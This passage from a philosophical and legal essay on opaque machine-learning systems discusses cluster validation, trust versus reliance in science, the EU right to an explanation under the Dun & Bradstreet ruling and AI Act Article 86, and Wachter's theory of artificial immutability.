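Testing for stability can also lead researchers to reject a real group. For example, four patients among 1,000 might have a rare disease that makes them unlike everyone else. If a researcher repeatedly analyses a random half of the data, nearly a third of the halves will contain at most one of the four, which is too few to reveal a group. The group would look unstable only because the disease is rare.

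Another substitute is usefulness, for example whether the groups differ in the number of strokes over the next ten years. In the blood pressure example they would, because stroke risk rises with blood pressure. But it rises gradually, so a cut at 140 or 160 would also produce groups with different risks. The division helps a doctor decide whom to treat first, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of patient.

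If the groups are used to predict strokes, an error rate can be measured by checking the predictions against who has a stroke. That error rate applies only to predicting strokes. If a hospital later used the groups to decide who needs a new diet, it would have to test them again for that purpose.

*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* describes another obstacle. To translate an unsupervised model's output into scientific concepts, researchers may need theoretical assumptions about the subject the model was supposed to clarify. For instance, psychiatrists might name a group of brain scans "early depression" because the scans fit their current theory of depression. They could not then use the group as independent evidence for that theory. The problem is most likely in exploratory research, where little theory guides the experiment, and explanation methods are poorly suited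 to solving it.

Durán argues that people should judge results of this kind against other knowledge and, for a drug, run clinical trials. He admits that reliability then depends on the people who interpret the output rather than on the system. That seems right for clustering. A new group of patients produced by a clustering program is a hypothesis, and there is little reason to believe it until someone has tested it in another way.

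### Are people any less opaque?

An experienced doctor may recognise a serious illness at a glance and be unable to say how. If patients accept her judgement because of her record, it seems inconsistent to demand stated criteria from a machine with a better record.

Koskinen accepts that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves, and that no one can list all the background assumptions behind their own work. She also accepts that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. But she distinguishes *trust* from *reliance*. Someone who relies on a rope can only be disappointed when it breaks, whereas a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted them. Trust of this kind is appropriate only towards someone who can take responsibility.

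Science has ways of keeping such trust reasonable. Researchers document their methods so that others can check them later, and reviewers question them. When a biologist uses a microscope she doesn't understand, she trusts the people who designed it, who can answer for how it works. Koskinen argues that scientists using an essentially opaque system have no one to trust in this way, because no one understands the system well enough to take full, informed responsibility for it. In her view, computational reliabilism correctly describes how scientists use such systems, but it deals only with reliance, not trust.

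In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) also separate responsibility from the ability to state a rule. They write mainly about soldiers and argue that soldiers' good judgement cannot be reduced to rules. They think people with sound judgement and enough knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without fully understanding it.

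This suggests a partial answer to Koskinen. A hospital can take responsibility for choosing a system, testing it and limiting its use, much as it does for a drug whose mechanism is unknown. It can also compensate patients the system harms. But it cannot answer for a choice inside the system that nobody has noticed, such as treating a missed illness in one group of patients as less serious than in another.

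Being able to question people also helps less than it may seem, because the doctor's explanation of how she reached her decision could be as inaccurate as a language model's account of how it added two numbers. But a patient can tell her about a symptom she overlooked and she can reconsider, or a medical board can hold her to what she said. These advantages come from the institutions around her as much as from her self-knowledge, and some of them could exist for decisions by machines too.

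### The right to an explanation

Black hole imaging rarely harms anyone, but decisions in criminal justice can. Doboszewski and Elder themselves, like Rudin, see good reasons for interpretable models in criminal justice, because a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision. European law gives people such a right in some cases.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her enough information about the assessment. The authority responsible for enforcing this ruling considered that the agency had already done enough, and the dispute reached a court in Vienna, which asked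 the Court of Justice what the customer was entitled to know.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice held that this includes a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data was used and how. If the organization that used the data believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

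Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Burrell's list of 1,899 weights would fail for this reason, although it is complete and accurate. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

A company can work out such a counterfactual by changing the data and running the model again, even if nobody can state the model's criterion. This makes the duty easier to meet for opaque systems. But a customer who is told "with 200 euros more income you would have got the contract" learns what would have helped, not whether the rule is reasonable. If several changes would have reversed the decision, the company can also choose which one to mention. The words "actually applied" set a stricter standard because they rule out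 explanations that are merely plausible.

This right generally covers only fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit and recruitment, even if a person makes the final decision. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

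Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so there is some doubt about when people can first use it.

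### Groups that the law does not recognise

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that an accurate explanation can still give a person no basis for complaint. Anti-discrimination laws protect people on grounds such as sex, ethnicity, religion and disability. Algorithms also sort people into groups that match none of these, such as dog owners or video gamers. Other groups have no everyday name, because their members share a pattern of clicks, scrolling or mouse movements.

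If a lender refuses people because an algorithm has grouped them by how they scroll, existing law may not help them unless the group overlaps enough with a protected one. They may not even know they belong to the group, and they have no shared identity to organise around. By contrast, a woman whom an employer rejects because of her sex can find others in the same position and point to a long history of such treatment.

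One traditional reason for protecting a characteristic is that people cannot change it. Wachter argues that membership of an algorithmic group can be just as hard to change in practice, which she calls *artificial immutability*. A person cannot leave a group if its criterion is hidden or vague, if it changes without notice, or if it depends on involuntary behaviour such as eye movements. She proposes extending legal protection to such groups.

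Any such law would need a limit, because every statistical decision puts people into groups, and insurers did this long before machine learning. Whether a criterion is hidden is a weak test on its own, since a lender could publish a rule about scrolling speed, and scrolling speed would still be a strange reason to refuse a loan. Evidence that fast scrollers repay less often would show that the lender's predictions are reliable, but an applicant could still object that the way she scrolls should not decide whether she gets a loan.
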